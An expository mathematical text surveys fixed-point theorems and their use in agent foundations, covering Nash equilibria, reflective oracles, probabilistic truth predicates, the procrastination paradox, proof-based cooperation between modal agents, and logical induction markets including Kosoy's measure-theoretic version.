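In the frameworks discussed so far, replacing a finite set with a continuous one has usually made theorems harder to prove, but for agents that reason about themselves, it can remove a contradiction. Suppose a predictor tells an agent whether it will take an umbrella, and the agent always does the opposite. If the predictor can answer only yes or no, either answer will be wrong. But suppose it can announce a probability p, and the agent then takes the umbrella with probability 1 − p. The prediction is then correct when p = 1/2.

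A correct prediction is a fixed point of the function that maps each announced prediction to the resulting behaviour. The function 1 − x has no fixed point on {0, 1}, but it has one on [0, 1]. Allowing probabilities doesn't always guarantee a correct prediction. Let p be the announced probability that an agent takes an umbrella. If the agent takes it when p is below 1/2 and leaves it otherwise, the true probability is always 1 or 0 and never equals p. If the agent may instead take it with any probability when p is exactly 1/2, a correct prediction exists again, at p = 1/2.

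### Three fixed-point theorems

| Theorem | Space | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | A nonempty, compact, convex set in n-dimensional space | A continuous function from the set to itself |
| Kakutani | The same | Takes each point to a nonempty convex subset, and has a closed graph |
| Glicksberg (also Fan) | A nonempty, compact, convex set in a locally convex space, which can have infinitely many dimensions | The same as for Kakutani |

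Under the hypotheses of each theorem, the map has a fixed point. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A map has a closed graph if, whenever points xₙ converge to x and points yₙ in the image of xₙ converge to y, y belongs to the image of x. A locally convex space is a vector space in which every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods.

In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem has a short proof. If f maps [0, 1] to itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so a continuous f must have f(x) = x for some x in [0, 1].

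If any one of the conditions fails, there may be no fixed point. The function x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is convex but not compact. A quarter turn of a circle is continuous but moves every point, and the circle is compact but not convex. The umbrella rule with a sharp threshold is discontinuous. Kakutani's theorem covers that rule if the agent can choose any probability at the threshold, but not if it can choose only 0 or 1 there, because {0, 1} is not convex. A finite set with two or more points is compact, and every function on it is continuous, so it lacks only convexity.

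With infinitely many dimensions, a closed and bounded set need not be compact. Take all infinite sequences x whose squared entries sum to at most 1, and map x to (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, …), where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This map has no fixed point. The squared entries of the new sequence always sum to 1, so a fixed point would have ‖x‖ = 1 and a first entry of 0. Each later entry would equal the one before it, so every entry would be 0, which contradicts ‖x‖ = 1.

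### Games with infinitely many choices or players

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. The loser would always gain by switching, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for both players to toss fair coins, because neither can gain by doing anything else.

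Every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium of this kind if players may randomise. The combinations of randomised strategies form a compact convex set. The best-response map sends each combination to the set of combinations in which every player responds optimally to it. Averaging two optimal responses gives another optimal response, so each of these sets is convex. The map has a closed graph because expected payoffs are continuous. Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

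Glicksberg's theorem extends the result to players who choose from a compact metric space, such as the set of prices from 0 to 1, if the payoffs are continuous. The probability distributions over a compact metric space form a compact convex set under weak convergence, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Compactness fails when two players each name an integer and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whatever distribution the opponent uses, the probability that their number is below N tends to 1 as N grows. A player can therefore get an expected payoff as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by deviating, so both players would have an expected payoff of 1. This is impossible because the payoffs sum to 0, so no equilibrium exists. The same argument rules out approximate equilibria in which each player could gain at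 most ε by deviating, for any ε below 1.

If the rules allow no integer above N, both players name N in equilibrium. As N increases, these strategies don't converge to any strategy in the unlimited game, because all the probability moves off to infinity. Distributions that are only finitely additive don't help either. If both players use one that gives each integer probability zero, the first player's expected payoff is −1 when we average over the second player's number first, and 1 when we average over the first player's number first.

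A compact set of choices doesn't guarantee an equilibrium unless the payoffs are also continuous. Suppose two players each name a number in [0, 1] and the larger number wins, except that 1 loses to everything below it. Against any fixed strategy, a player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a number just below 1, so the previous argument still applies.

A game can also lack an equilibrium because it has infinitely many players, even if each has only two actions. Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and so on each decide whether to join a club. Joining gives a payoff of 1 if finitely many players join and −1 if infinitely many do, and staying out gives 0. The players randomise independently, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law the probability that finitely many join is either 0 or 1. If it is 1, everyone prefers to join, so infinitely many do. If it is 0, everyone prefers to stay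 out, so nobody joins. The payoffs are discontinuous because whether finitely many players join depends on all the players' choices together, but not on the choices of any finite group.

### Reflective oracles

Game theory usually treats players as separate from the world they act in. This separation fails if the players are ordinary programs that predict each other by running each other's code. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Two such programs would never finish running, and even if they did, they couldn't both predict correctly and make the winning choice. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this by giving every program access to the same oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs with access to it do.

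A question consists of a program M and a rational number p. Suppose M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if its answer O(M, p) satisfies three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer 0 or 1 at random, with any probabilities.

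The answers to different calls are independent, even when the question is the same.

A program can query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.3, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.3, q would have to be 1, and if it were below 0.3, q would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. A program can use many queries to narrow down its own output probability to any accuracy, but it can't determine whether the probability is exactly 0.3, so it can't use that fact to make the prediction wrong.

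An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose the better one. Suppose its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let u₁ and u₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0. The agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 does so with probability above 1/2, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. It takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents play a game, the oracle is reflective on their questions if and only if they play a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium of the game has an oracle that produces it, so the oracle, rather than the players, determines which equilibrium they play.

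The proof that a reflective oracle exists works with infinitely many programs and questions at once. It assigns each question a probability that the oracle answers 1, and each program a probability that it outputs 1. The set of all possible assignments is an infinite product of copies of [0, 1]. This product is convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which states that any product of compact spaces is compact.

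The map takes each old assignment to the set of new assignments that meet two conditions. First, the new number for a question must be 1 if the program's old number is above p and 0 if it is below p, and can be anything if they are equal. Second, the new number for a program must follow from the old numbers after one step of computation. For example, if the program's next step is to call the oracle, its new number is the average of the old numbers for the two programs that continue from there, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers.

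The images are nonempty and convex. The graph is also closed. If a program's number is above p in the limit, it is above p from some point on, so the answer is 1 from then on and in the limit. If the number equals p in the limit, any answer is allowed. The infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem then gives an assignment that is correct about itself.

The proof avoids a discontinuity by following programs one step at a time. Take a program that calls the oracle until it answers 1, and then outputs 1. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 on each call. If q is positive, the program outputs 1 with probability 1, but if q = 0, it runs forever. The proof assigns the program a number e and requires that e = q + (1 − q)e. This gives e = 1 when q is positive and allows any e when q = 0, so the graph stays closed. For programs that may run forever, the proof guarantees only that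 e lies between the probability that the program outputs 1 and the probability that it doesn't output 0.

A program has read only finitely many answers when it halts, so it can't respond to what infinitely many others do, as the players in the club example can. If n questions lead only to each other and each program makes at most B oracle calls, Fallenstein and colleagues don't need the infinite-dimensional theorem. They turn the questions into a game with n(2B + 1) players and two actions each, and the game's equilibria determine the oracle's answers.

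### From two outputs to infinitely many

The original oracles describe programs that output 0 or 1. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends them to any finite set of outputs. With three outputs, applying the binary definition to each output separately can give numbers that don't add up to 1 when a program may run forever. The extended definition therefore requires the numbers for each program to form a probability distribution. The set of probability distributions on a finite set is compact and convex, so the fixed-point proof still works.

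For infinitely many outputs, this stronger requirement leads to a contradiction. Suppose the oracle gave every program a probability distribution over the integers. A program could use the oracle to draw a number from its own distribution, add 1 and output the result. It would halt with probability 1, so its distribution would have to match its behaviour, and the probability of n + 1 would equal the probability of n for every n. That would be a uniform distribution on the integers, which doesn't exist. If the outputs instead run from 0 to N − 1, and adding 1 to N − 1 gives 0, the answer is 1/N for each. The integer version also has a consistent answer if the probabilities can sum to less than 1, in which case they are all 0 and the program searches forever.

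The same limit applies to actions. An agent with finitely many actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on. With infinitely many actions, the comparisons may never end. In the larger-integer game, no oracle can make two programs always halt with a best response, because their outputs would form an equilibrium and the game has none.

A game with finitely many actions and observations at each step can still last forever. Wyeth and colleagues study players in such games who don't know each other's strategies and learn from what they observe. There are uncountably many possible strategies, so no prior can give each one positive probability. But only countably many can be computed by programs with access to a given reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues show that this class contains optimal responses to beliefs about strategies in the class. Rewards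 lie between 0 and 1, and the weights on future rewards have a finite sum, so the distant future has little effect on the weighted total.

The fixed-point theorem proves that an oracle exists without giving a way to compute it. Wyeth and colleagues, extending earlier work by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, although nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is. A later section covers predictors built on reflective oracles, such as those in Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026).

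### A probabilistic truth predicate

By Tarski's theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the (coded) true sentences of that language. If one existed, we could write a sentence that is true exactly when the formula classifies it as false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a "loophole" in the theorem, which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found by replacing truth with probability.

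"Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" starts with a language that can express statements about its own sentences and adds a symbol P for a function that assigns those sentences probabilities. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that some distribution over models of the language makes each sentence φ true with probability P(φ). Ideally, P would also be accurate about its own values, so that whenever P(φ) is in [a, b], the sentence "P(φ) is in [a, b]" would have probability 1.

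That requirement is inconsistent. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 1. If P(G) is less than 1, the function assigns probability 1 to that fact, so G has probability 1. If P(G) equals 1, the function assigns probability 1 to that fact, so G has probability 0. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from basic axioms about probability and one further principle, that whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1.

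Christiano and colleagues require a probability function P to be accurate about its own values only for strict inequalities. If a < P(φ) < b for rational numbers a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b". P can then represent its own values to any accuracy, but not exactly. For a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.5, the only consistent probability is 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that logical inductors, which a later section describes, assign such sentences prices that converge on the threshold. Their construction uses Brouwer's theorem to set each day's prices.

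The existence proof resembles the one for reflective oracles. The coherent functions that give the axioms probability 1 form a compact convex subset of an infinite product of copies of [0, 1]. The map takes a function P to the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every true strict inequality about P. This set always has at least one member, because we can interpret the symbol as P and give each sentence probability 1 if it is then true and 0 if it is false. If P is the limit of a sequence of functions and a < P(φ) < b, the functions in the sequence eventually satisfy the same inequality, so the graph is closed. This step would fail if the inequalities included their endpoints, because P(φ) can equal b while every function in the sequence gives φ a probability above b. Like the original proof for oracles, this one doesn't show how to compute the function, as *Reflection in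 Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges.

The sentence G, which states that P(G) < 1, shows a drawback of the weaker requirement. P(G) can't be below 1, for the same reason as before, so it equals 1. The function therefore gives probability 1 to P(G) < 1, and also to P(G) > 1 − 1/n for each positive integer n. But any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, so the sentence "P(G) > 1 − 1/n for every positive integer n" has probability 0, although each of its instances has probability 1.

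This is consistent only because the models can contain nonstandard integers, which are larger than every ordinary integer. In those models, the gap between P(G) and 1 is smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n but not for some nonstandard one. If we allowed only ordinary integers, countable additivity would give the general sentence probability 1, and no such function would exist.

The fixed-point proof also shows that the problem arises because the probability functions that treat the integers correctly do not form a closed set, so the set is not compact. Suppose the nth function in a sequence gives probability 1 to "c equals n", where c is a constant. Every function in the sequence gives probability 0 to "c differs from every integer", and so does their limit. But the limit also gives probability 1 to "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on, so it does not treat the integers correctly.

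Requiring ordinary integers also makes Tarski's theorem apply again. Every true statement of arithmetic would then have probability 1 and every false one probability 0, so a formula that defined the probabilities would define truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this argument to show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities over a language that contains arithmetic.

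### The procrastination paradox

Similarly, an agent can keep expecting some later version of itself to do an important task without any particular version ever doing it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that this can happen when an agent trusts its future versions too simply. They call it the procrastination paradox.

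Suppose a button needs pressing once, at any time, and agents 1, 2, 3 and so on each get one chance to press it. Each agent presses if the probability that a later agent presses is below 1. If that probability is 1, pressing makes no difference, and the agent may press or not. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* analyzes this case for agents that consult a reflective oracle.

Let bᵢ be the probability the oracle assigns to "agent i or a later one presses". Suppose bᵢ is below 1. Then bᵢ₊₁ is also below 1, since it covers fewer agents, so agent i presses for certain. That makes bᵢ equal to 1, which is a contradiction, so bᵢ = 1 for every i. Each agent may then leave the button alone. If they all do, the oracle's probabilities still satisfy every condition, even though every agent is certain that somebody will press the button and nobody ever does.

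A last agent prevents this. If there are N agents, the probability that someone presses after agent N is 0, so agent N presses unless it is certain somebody already has, and the button gets pressed either way. Without a last agent, the program for "agent i or a later one presses" depends on the program for agent i + 1, which depends on the next, without end. If no agent presses, the conditions reduce to b₁ = b₂ = b₃ = …, the same chain of equations that had two solutions in the causal models with infinitely many variables. Only "all 1" remains here, because the agents' rule excludes "all 0".

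Discounting also solves the problem. If pressing at step t is worth γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, waiting one step loses at least a fraction 1 − γ of the value, so each agent presses immediately even if it is certain that the next one would. Without discounting, pressing at any step is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0, so the payoff is discontinuous. As the press moves later, the outcome matches never pressing for more and more steps, but its value stays at 1. A commenter on the post doubts that utilities should always be continuous, since continuity would imply that a wonderful civilisation that lasts for some finite time is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

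Another commenter finds it hard to take the paradox seriously, because many reasoning methods fail in infinite situations and real agents are unlikely to face them. The reply is that a person sees immediately that somebody has to press the button, so a theory that doesn't imply this has not captured how people reason about infinite cases. One can build agents that do press, but according to the discussion they lose some of the trust in their successors that the theory was meant to provide. A finite horizon avoids the paradox by guaranteeing a press by step N, but this helps little when N is large, since the agents may still wait a billion steps if N is a billion.

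### Cooperation by proof

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Agents that play Nash equilibria, including those with reflective oracles, therefore defect. Programs that read each other's source code can do better. The simplest such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. If two programs simulate each other instead, the result is an endless regress. Levine describes ending the regress by having each program sometimes act without simulating.

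*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems possible from their definition. Peano arithmetic proves that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it also proves φ. So it proves that both FairBots cooperate, and therefore they do.

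FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although FairBot could safely defect. To cooperate, PrudentBot needs a second proof, showing that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. This proof may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

These programs are all modal agents. Each has a finite formula that determines its action from what is provable about how its opponent acts toward it and toward simpler modal agents. We can calculate how two modal agents act toward each other by using a Kripke frame, which here is a chain of levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "φ is provable" counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so everything counts as provable there. The agents' real actions are the ones that stay the same from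 some level on.

| Agent whose action is shown | Opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot | DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

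The calculation always ends because the formulas are finite. Once a provability claim is false at some level, it is false at all higher levels, so each claim changes at most once. If no claim changes from one level to the next, none will change later. So if the calculation involves m such claims, including those about simpler agents, the actions settle by level m, and a finite chain of levels is enough.

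The chain also needs a bottom level, which gives the formulas exactly one solution. If the levels went down forever, two FairBots could satisfy their formulas either by cooperating at every level or by defecting at every level. Reflective oracles don't guarantee a unique solution, since a game can have several equilibria and the oracle can correspond to any of them.

A finite formula also limits how well a modal agent can predict others. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K, which defect at levels 0 to K whatever the opponent does, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot does so at every level from some n onward, so if K is at least n, it also defects against WaitFairBot at level K. After level K, WaitFairBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates at every level from K to the one before the current level,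 so it never cooperates with this agent. The agent can therefore reach mutual cooperation with only finitely many members of the family.

The formulas are especially simple with two actions, because a single true-or-false sentence can describe the choice. Any finite number of actions needs only finitely many sentences. But Barasz and colleagues note that in larger games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot face a coordination or bargaining problem, and the theory doesn't explain how to solve it. With infinitely many actions, a formula that considers all of them would need a quantifier, such as "for every action", or infinitely many claims of provability, so the argument that the actions settle by a fixed level no longer applies. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there are tractable ways to study agents whose formulas use quantifiers.

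## Logical induction beyond sentences and daily steps

FairBot treats a claim as either proved or not, but a reasoner often needs some degree of confidence in a mathematical claim before anyone has proved it. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires every provable sentence to have probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a market in which each sentence has a price between 0 and 1 that serves as its probability. The prices must not allow any efficient trader to make unlimited profits at limited risk.

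The construction handles infinitely many sentences and traders, but only finitely many on any one day. Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea from sentences to compact spaces, but her version does not provide an algorithm. The method fails on the integers, which are not compact.

### A market in sentences

The language has countably many sentences. A share of a sentence φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise. By day n, a slow deductive process has proved a finite set of theorems, such as all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters.

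A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares of each of finitely many sentences to buy or sell, as a function of the prices so far. This function must be continuous because otherwise a trader could buy a sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above. No price would balance those trades, just as no prediction is correct for the umbrella rule with a sharp threshold.

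Some sentences never get a proof or a disproof, so payouts alone can't measure a trader's wealth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value its holdings separately in each "world", an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if every theorem proved by that day is true in it and it respects "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

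Suppose φ costs 20 cents, ψ costs 30 cents, and the deductive process has proved "φ or ψ" but will never prove or disprove either one. Together, one share of each costs 50 cents and is worth at least a dollar in every plausible world. If the prices never changed, a trader could exploit the market by buying both every day. *Market Logic I* says that an earlier draft used explicit exchange rules, under which anyone with a share of φ and a share of "not φ" could swap the pair for a dollar, and that either version approximates classical probability only because it assumes classical logic.

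The definition of a logical inductor depends on infinite time. If the market closed after day N, every trader's gains would have an upper bound, so any prices would satisfy the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one after arbitrary changes to its prices on finitely many days.

### How the market sets each day's prices

Suppose first that there is only one trader, whose strategy for today mentions k sentences. The possible prices for those sentences form the cube [0, 1]^k. Consider a map that adjusts each price according to the trader's demand:

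new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought))

Sales count as negative purchases. The map is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At the fixed point, the trader buys only sentences that cost a dollar and sells only sentences that cost nothing, since any other trade would move the price. Neither trade can make a profit in any world. For example, a trader who buys 0.7 − p shares at price p stops trading at 0.7. One who buys 2 − p shares drives the price up to 1 and pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar.

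The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some that limit the trader's profit on day n to 2^−n dollars in every world. There are uncountably many worlds, but only the truth values of the k sentences matter, so the algorithm has at most 2^k cases to check. The errors add up to less than a dollar over all days.

The market has to withstand infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues first give each trader a budget of b dollars. Every day, the algorithm calculates how much the trader could lose in each plausible world and scales down the day's trades so that the total loss never exceeds b. This again requires comparing only finitely many cases. The minimum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous, so the scaled strategy is still valid.

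The algorithm then combines all the efficient traders into a single trading firm. It enumerates them by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. The firm contains a copy of trader k for every whole-number budget b, with weight 2^(−k−b). The algorithm can compute this infinite sum. Trader k starts on day k, so at most n traders are active on day n. The algorithm can also bound what those traders could have lost so far. All budgets above that bound lead to the same trades, so it adds up their weights and treats them as a single budget.

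Finally, the algorithm chooses each day's prices to keep the firm's total profit below one dollar. The firm's losses can't exceed the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is two dollars. If trader k always loses less than b dollars and gains G in some plausible world, the firm gains at least 2^(−k−b)G − 2 there. G is therefore less than 3 × 2^(k+b), so no efficient trader exploits the market.

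| Part of the construction | On day n | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a nonzero price | Finitely many | Countably many |
| Theorems proved | Finitely many | All theorems of the theory |
| Worlds to compare | At most 2^k cases for k sentences | Uncountably many |
| Active traders | At most n | All efficient traders |
| Separate budgets | Finitely many | Every whole number |
| Prices | Rational, with error at most 2^−n | Real numbers |

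The bound on G is finite for each trader but can be enormous. For example, trader 50, with a budget of one dollar, could gain almost seven quadrillion dollars. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only asymptotically or in the limit, and that the algorithm is impractical.

### Infinite theories and quantifiers

The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the theory. They give probability 1 only to theorems and 0 only to sentences the theory refutes. If the price of a sentence that the theory can't refute tended to 0, a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar in total, but its shares would be worth an unlimited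 amount in worlds where the sentence is true.

Similarly, the limiting prices give positive probability to any consistent set of axioms all being true together, even if the set is infinite, as long as a program can list it. If each axiom of set theory instead had an independent probability of 1/2, all of them together would have probability 0. No program can compute the limiting prices exactly. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* finds the same pattern in a weakened inductive logic, whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic but not computable.

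Logical inductors handle quantified sentences less well than bounded ones. For any computable function f, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns probability near 1 on day n to the sentence that no contradiction has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, because the deductive process never rules out worlds where a contradiction has a proof whose length is a nonstandard integer, as in the models behind the probabilistic truth predicate.

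Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that the market ignores how a claim such as "some x satisfies P" relates to claims about particular numbers. This overstates the problem when the theory includes the usual rules for quantifiers, because the limiting prices are then consistent with every provable implication. They are right, though, that the probability of a general claim need not be the limit of the probabilities that it holds for all numbers up to n.

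Checking a quantified claim for numbers up to t, and letting t grow, doesn't always settle it. For example, "some x is at least as large as every y" is true among the numbers up to any t but false among all numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that no computable payout rule converges to the truth for every sentence once the language allows four alternating quantifiers. In their alternative, the owner of a share in "some x satisfies P" may exchange it for a share in "some x in S satisfies P", for any finite set S the owner chooses. For "every x satisfies P", the opponent chooses the finite set. The prices in this game don't always match what traders believe, so they lack a standard property of prediction markets.

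### Real-valued quantities

Logical inductors can also estimate numbers, such as the output of a long computation. Garrabrant and colleagues consider any quantity X that the theory proves has a unique value between 0 and 1. With precision k, they define its expected value as

E(X) = (1/k) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/k) + … + P(X > (k − 1)/k)].

If X is known to be 0.6 and k = 4, the first three probabilities are 1 and the last is 0, so the estimate is 0.75. The error is at most 1/k, and on day n, k is set to n. Because the estimate is an average of k prices, it can't exceed 1. The more familiar method multiplies the probability of each small interval by a value in it and adds the products. That sum could exceed 1 early in the process, when the market may give high prices to several incompatible intervals.

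Any quantity with known bounds can be rescaled to fit this definition. The budgeting step fails for unbounded quantities. If X has no upper bound, a trader who sells a share that pays X dollars has no limit on its possible loss, so any finite budget would reduce the sale to zero. Traders could then correct a price that is too low, but not one that is too high.

If X is a natural number, traders could buy and sell "X > 0", "X > 1" and so on separately, since each of these pays at most a dollar and the expected value of X is the sum of their probabilities. But suppose that on day n the market assigns probability 1/n to X = n and the remaining probability to X = 0. The expected value is 1 every day, while the probability of "X > i" tends to 0 for every i, so the limiting distribution has an expected value of 0. Ruling this out requires a common bound on the tails, meaning that for every ε there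 is an m such that the probabilities of "X > i" for i ≥ m add up to less than ε on every day.

### Prices as probability measures

Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, replaces the worlds with the points of a compact Polish space X. Truth assignments that respect "and", "or" and "not" form one such space, and infinite sequences of numbers in [0, 1] form another. The other parts of the market change accordingly:

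| Logical induction | Kosoy's version |
|---|---|
| Prices of sentences | A probability measure μ on X |
| Theorems proved by day n | A closed set X_n of outcomes still possible, contained in the previous day's set |
| Shares bought and sold | A continuous function τ(μ, x), the payment if the outcome is x |
| Cost of the trade | The expected value of τ(μ, x) under μ |

The closed sets correspond to deduction because each new theorem rules out the worlds in which it is false. An early draft by Garrabrant and colleagues also described deduction as a shrinking set of worlds. Compactness ensures that at least one outcome is never ruled out, since the sets in a decreasing sequence of nonempty closed subsets of a compact space always have a point in common. This can fail in a space that is not compact, such as the real line, where the closed sets [n, ∞) have no point in common.

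Real-valued quantities need no special treatment, because a trader can buy any share whose payment varies continuously with the quantity, though not one whose payment jumps. For a quantity x in [0, 1], a trader can't buy a share that pays a dollar exactly when x > 0.5, only one whose payment rises continuously from 0 to 1 around that point. Sentences don't have this problem, because the set of worlds in which a sentence is true is both open and closed, which makes the share's payment continuous.

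A measure μ clears the market if the cost of the trader's portfolio equals the most it could pay, so that the trader can't make a profit in any outcome. Kosoy proves that such a measure always exists:

1. For each μ, let K(μ) be the set of measures ν under which the expected payment of the portfolio τ(μ, ·) equals its maximum. These measures put all their probability on the outcomes where the portfolio pays the most.
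2. K(μ) is nonempty. Because X is compact, the payment reaches its maximum at some point, and the measure that gives that point probability 1 belongs to K(μ).
3. K(μ) is convex, since an average of two such measures has the same expected payment.
4. The graph of K is closed. Suppose μᵢ converges to μ, νᵢ converges to ν, and each νᵢ is in K(μᵢ). Because τ is continuous, the payments under μᵢ converge to those under μ uniformly over all outcomes. The expected payments and the maxima therefore both converge, so they are also equal in the limit, and ν is in K(μ).
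5. As in games with a compact set of choices, the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem then gives a measure μ that belongs to K(μ), and this measure clears the market.

The proof uses the compactness of X twice, to get the maximum in step 2 and to apply the fixed-point theorem in step 5. Step 4 uses the trader's continuity to show that the graph is closed. Budgets and the trading firm carry over almost unchanged. A minimum over a compact set replaces the minimum over finitely many worlds, and the infinite sum over budgets only has to converge. For any countable family of traders, every trader in the family with bounded losses also has bounded gains in the resulting market.

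In exchange, Kosoy gives up every computational guarantee. The original algorithm computes a finite table of prices each day. Here, a fixed-point theorem shows that each day's measure exists but provides no method for finding it. The traders need not be computable either. On some early day, an original logical inductor may price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent because it has not yet learned how the sentences are related. A probability measure on consistent worlds satisfies all such relations from the first day, so it leaves out part of the uncertainty that logical induction was designed to model.

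One could try to restore the algorithm by searching through measures that give rational probabilities to finitely many points, since these approximate every measure on X. The search would work if a program could compute the traders' payments and their maxima to any accuracy, but Kosoy doesn't pursue this approach.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) applies the same method to predicting an infinite sequence of observations, each in a compact Polish space. After each observation, a forecaster gives a probability distribution over all the ways the sequence could continue. Gamblers bet against these forecasts, and a forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler can't make unlimited gains without risking unlimited losses.

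Kosoy proves that for any countable set of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all. No forecaster can dominate every gambler, even for sequences of bits. For any forecaster, there is a gambler who always bets a dollar on whichever value of the next bit the forecaster considers less likely, or on either value if they are equally likely. In the sequence where this gambler is always right, it gains at least 50 cents per bet and never risks more than a dollar. There are uncountably many gamblers of this kind, so a countable list can leave out the one that beats a given forecaster.

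Kosoy uses dominance to learn incomplete models, which describe some features of the environment and leave the rest open. For example, a model might require that every second bit equals the one before it, without restricting the other bits. Formally, an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences. For any countable list of such models, Kosoy constructs a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the list that is true of the environment. In the example, the forecaster learns to predict every second bit from the one before it, however complicated the other bits are.

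The proof assigns gamblers to each model. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the set. A gambler makes such a bet when the forecast is too far from the model, but only after its earlier bets are nearly settled. If the model is true and the forecasts fail to converge to it, the gambler's profits are unbounded with probability 1, which contradicts dominance.

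If there are finitely many possible observations, there are finitely many histories of each length, and one can choose a forecast for each history separately. With real-valued observations there are uncountably many histories, and choosing forecasts arbitrarily could produce a forecaster that isn't measurable. Kosoy uses a selection theorem to choose the forecasts so that the forecaster is measurable.

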